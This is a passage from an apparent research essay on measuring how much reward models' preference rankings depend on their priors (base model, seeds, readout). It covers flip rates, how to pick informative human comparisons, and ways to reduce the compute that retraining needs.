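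*RewardBench 2* discloses the base model and training data for each reward model it trained. For each combination of the two, its main breakdown of scores gives only the best result across training settings and seeds. That is reasonable for finding a good combination, but it doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) comes closer to testing prior dependence because it looks at individual answers. Ten reward models trained under identical conditions gave the same answer different scores, with a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. The gap between their scores for accepted and rejected answers also varied, though much less for reasoning problems. All ten had the same architecture and base model, so the study covers only a narrow set of priors.

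For values, the most informative example may be Liu and colleagues' study of opinions in political survey questions. They repeated every stage of training with three seeds and published the variation for several base models and training methods. With reinforcement learning alone, the typical standard deviation between seeds on one measure was 0.064 for both a Qwen model and an OLMo model. It fell to 0.033 and 0.037 when DPO came first. Readers could not have learned from an accuracy figure that the seed's influence depended on the training method.

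Christian and colleagues (2026) published their code, training settings and model checkpoints, so anyone can score new pairs with the reward models they trained. They also fixed their random seeds to make the runs reproducible, but measuring how much the results would vary requires runs with more seeds.

None of these papers appears to give a flip rate for pairs outside the queried region. The base model, seeds and readout would fit into a few lines of a model card, the short document that developers publish alongside a model, but the flip rate and the test pairs would need an appendix.

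Bayesian statisticians have had methods for such tests for decades, but a 2017 review by van de Schoot and colleagues found that applied studies rarely report sensitivity checks. Kallioinen and colleagues, who cite this finding, call the checks a critical step in Bayesian work and suspect that the older methods were too hard to fit into ordinary practice. Developers of neural reward models have a stronger reason to skip them, since each new base model requires another training run. Once the models are trained, though, scoring a few thousand pairs with each of them takes little compute.

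Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting a prior until the diagnostics look good, and their warning applies here too. A developer who tries eight base models and drops the three that reverse important preferences can truthfully report that the remaining five agree. Listing the dropped models shows readers that the agreement came from selection.

### Asking people about disputed pairs

The same table can guide the collection of new comparisons. If the five models are equally plausible, the expected information from asking one person about a pair is

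h(average of p) − average of h(p)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is much like Bıyık and colleagues' rule for choosing questions, except that the uncertainty comes from several priors instead of one. An answer is worth 0.11 bits for pair 4, 0.07 for pair 5, 0.06 for pair 6 and 0.03 for pair 2. Pairs 1 and 3 are worth only about 0.01 each. Pair 3 splits the models three to two, yet one answer reveals almost nothing about which model is right, since all of them predict a nearly even split.

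Suppose 20 people compare the behaviours in pair 4, and 15 choose the first. Their answers multiply the odds of model A against model C by about 4,700. They hardly distinguish A from D, so the developer should ask about pair 5 next. The answers are direct evidence about pair 4 whichever models are in the test, but concluding that C is also wrong about pair 5 requires assuming that one of the five models is right about everything. An implicit readout could easily be wrong about one pair and right about the other.

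A developer who asks people only about disputed pairs will miss errors that all the models share. For example, people might prefer the second behaviour in pair 1, even though every model gives the first a probability of at least 0.80. The developer should therefore spend part of the budget on randomly chosen pairs.

In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) study a related system for deciding when to refer a classifier's prediction to a human expert. The decision depends on how clearly an ensemble favours one answer and how much each model's prediction changes when the input changes slightly. With fine-tuned language models, ensembles left far fewer errors unchecked than a single model did, with a moderate increase in referrals.

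Their analysis assumes that the expert always gives the right label, which is a strong assumption for the hardest comparisons. Someone choosing between two long programs, or between two plans whose effects will take years to appear, may pick the more convincing one even if it is worse. More such labels would lower the flip rate by bringing the models into agreement about what looks right to annotators, but the scores might be no better. For code or mathematics, a program can sometimes check the result instead. Where neither people nor programs can judge, it is more honest to list the pair as unresolved and keep the system from acting on that preference.

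Human answers also cost money. It takes about 100 answers to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share of people who prefer one behaviour to another. Doing this for 1,000 pairs of behaviours would take 100,000 answers, more than the Skywork data set contains. Fewer answers are enough if the developer only needs to know which behaviour most people prefer and the preference is strong.

### How wide the class of priors should be

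Any of these measures can look reassuring if the developer varies the prior very little. In the table, the flip rate is 17% if the test includes only the new seed, and a developer who stopped there could describe the reward model as fairly robust. For the same reward model, adding the implicit readout raises the rate to 33%, and adding base model D raises it to 67%. Adding E does not change it further.

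A narrow test is still useful when it finds a flip. Stephenson and colleagues point out that letting more parts of a model vary can only increase the sensitivity, so a decision that fails a narrow test would also fail a wider one. If a narrow test finds no flips, a wider one still might, so a developer should never publish a flip rate of zero without listing the priors tested.

Developers can also reduce disagreement between models without learning anything new about people's preferences. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) offers several ways to make equally good models agree. One method finds two models that disagree strongly, uses held-out labels to see which does worse where they disagree, and corrects that model. This makes sense where labels exist, but the method then applies the correction to new cases where the same two models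 disagree in the same direction. For behaviour that people haven't compared, that step would amount to another prior, so any test of prior dependence should use the models as they were before such corrections.

The opposite complaint, that a wide enough class of reward functions makes every reward model look arbitrary, is correct. If the class contains all reward functions that fit the comparisons, every pair outside the queried region flips. The flip rate is then 100% however careful the developer was, and reporting it only restates the definition of the region.

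A report can avoid this problem by showing how the result changes as the class of models grows. Marx and colleagues compute ambiguity and discrepancy at every accuracy tolerance, so nobody has to choose one in advance. For reward models, the class could grow by adding new seeds, then new readouts, then new base models, as in the sequence from 17% to 67%. A reader who thinks the other base models are unsuitable can use the 33% figure and say why.

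The developer can also rule out some priors with easy questions. If a candidate model prefers an insult to a polite answer, few people would defend its prior as reasonable, no matter how well the model fits the original comparisons. But once the developer uses such questions to select models, the questions are part of the evidence and can no longer serve as test pairs.

### The cost of retraining

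Retraining from several base models takes the most compute of any part of the test. Testing every combination of three base models, two readouts and two seeds takes twelve runs. Changing one factor at a time, as in the invented table, takes only five, but it would miss a preference that flips only when the base model and the readout change together.

A developer can produce varied reward models with fewer resources. Ten separate reward models built on Gemma 2B would take up about 90 gigabytes, according to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which instead attaches nine extra readouts to one partly trained model. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) uses dropout to generate competing models. Both methods keep the base model fixed, so they omit what may be the largest source of disagreement about values. They are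 better suited to finding pairs whose ranking flips under small changes, before the developer spends money on full runs.

Smaller training sets can also reduce the cost. Ahrabian and colleagues compared many base models by training each on the same small set of comparisons, though they caution that larger sets might reveal different behaviour in some models. A developer could use such runs to pick the two or three base models whose results differ most from those of the planned one, then train only those on all the comparisons. Choosing the models that differ most makes the test harder to pass and more likely, for the same money, to reveal a prior that would change a decision.

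Most groups could not afford to pretrain new base models just for this purpose. Fine-tuning openly available ones costs far less, and a company that builds its own models will often have earlier versions it could use. These may be weaker than the current model, so some disagreements will reflect missing knowledge instead of an equally reasonable prior. They should be included only if their held-out accuracy matches, and human answers on a sample of the disputed pairs would help to distinguish missing knowledge from a different prior.
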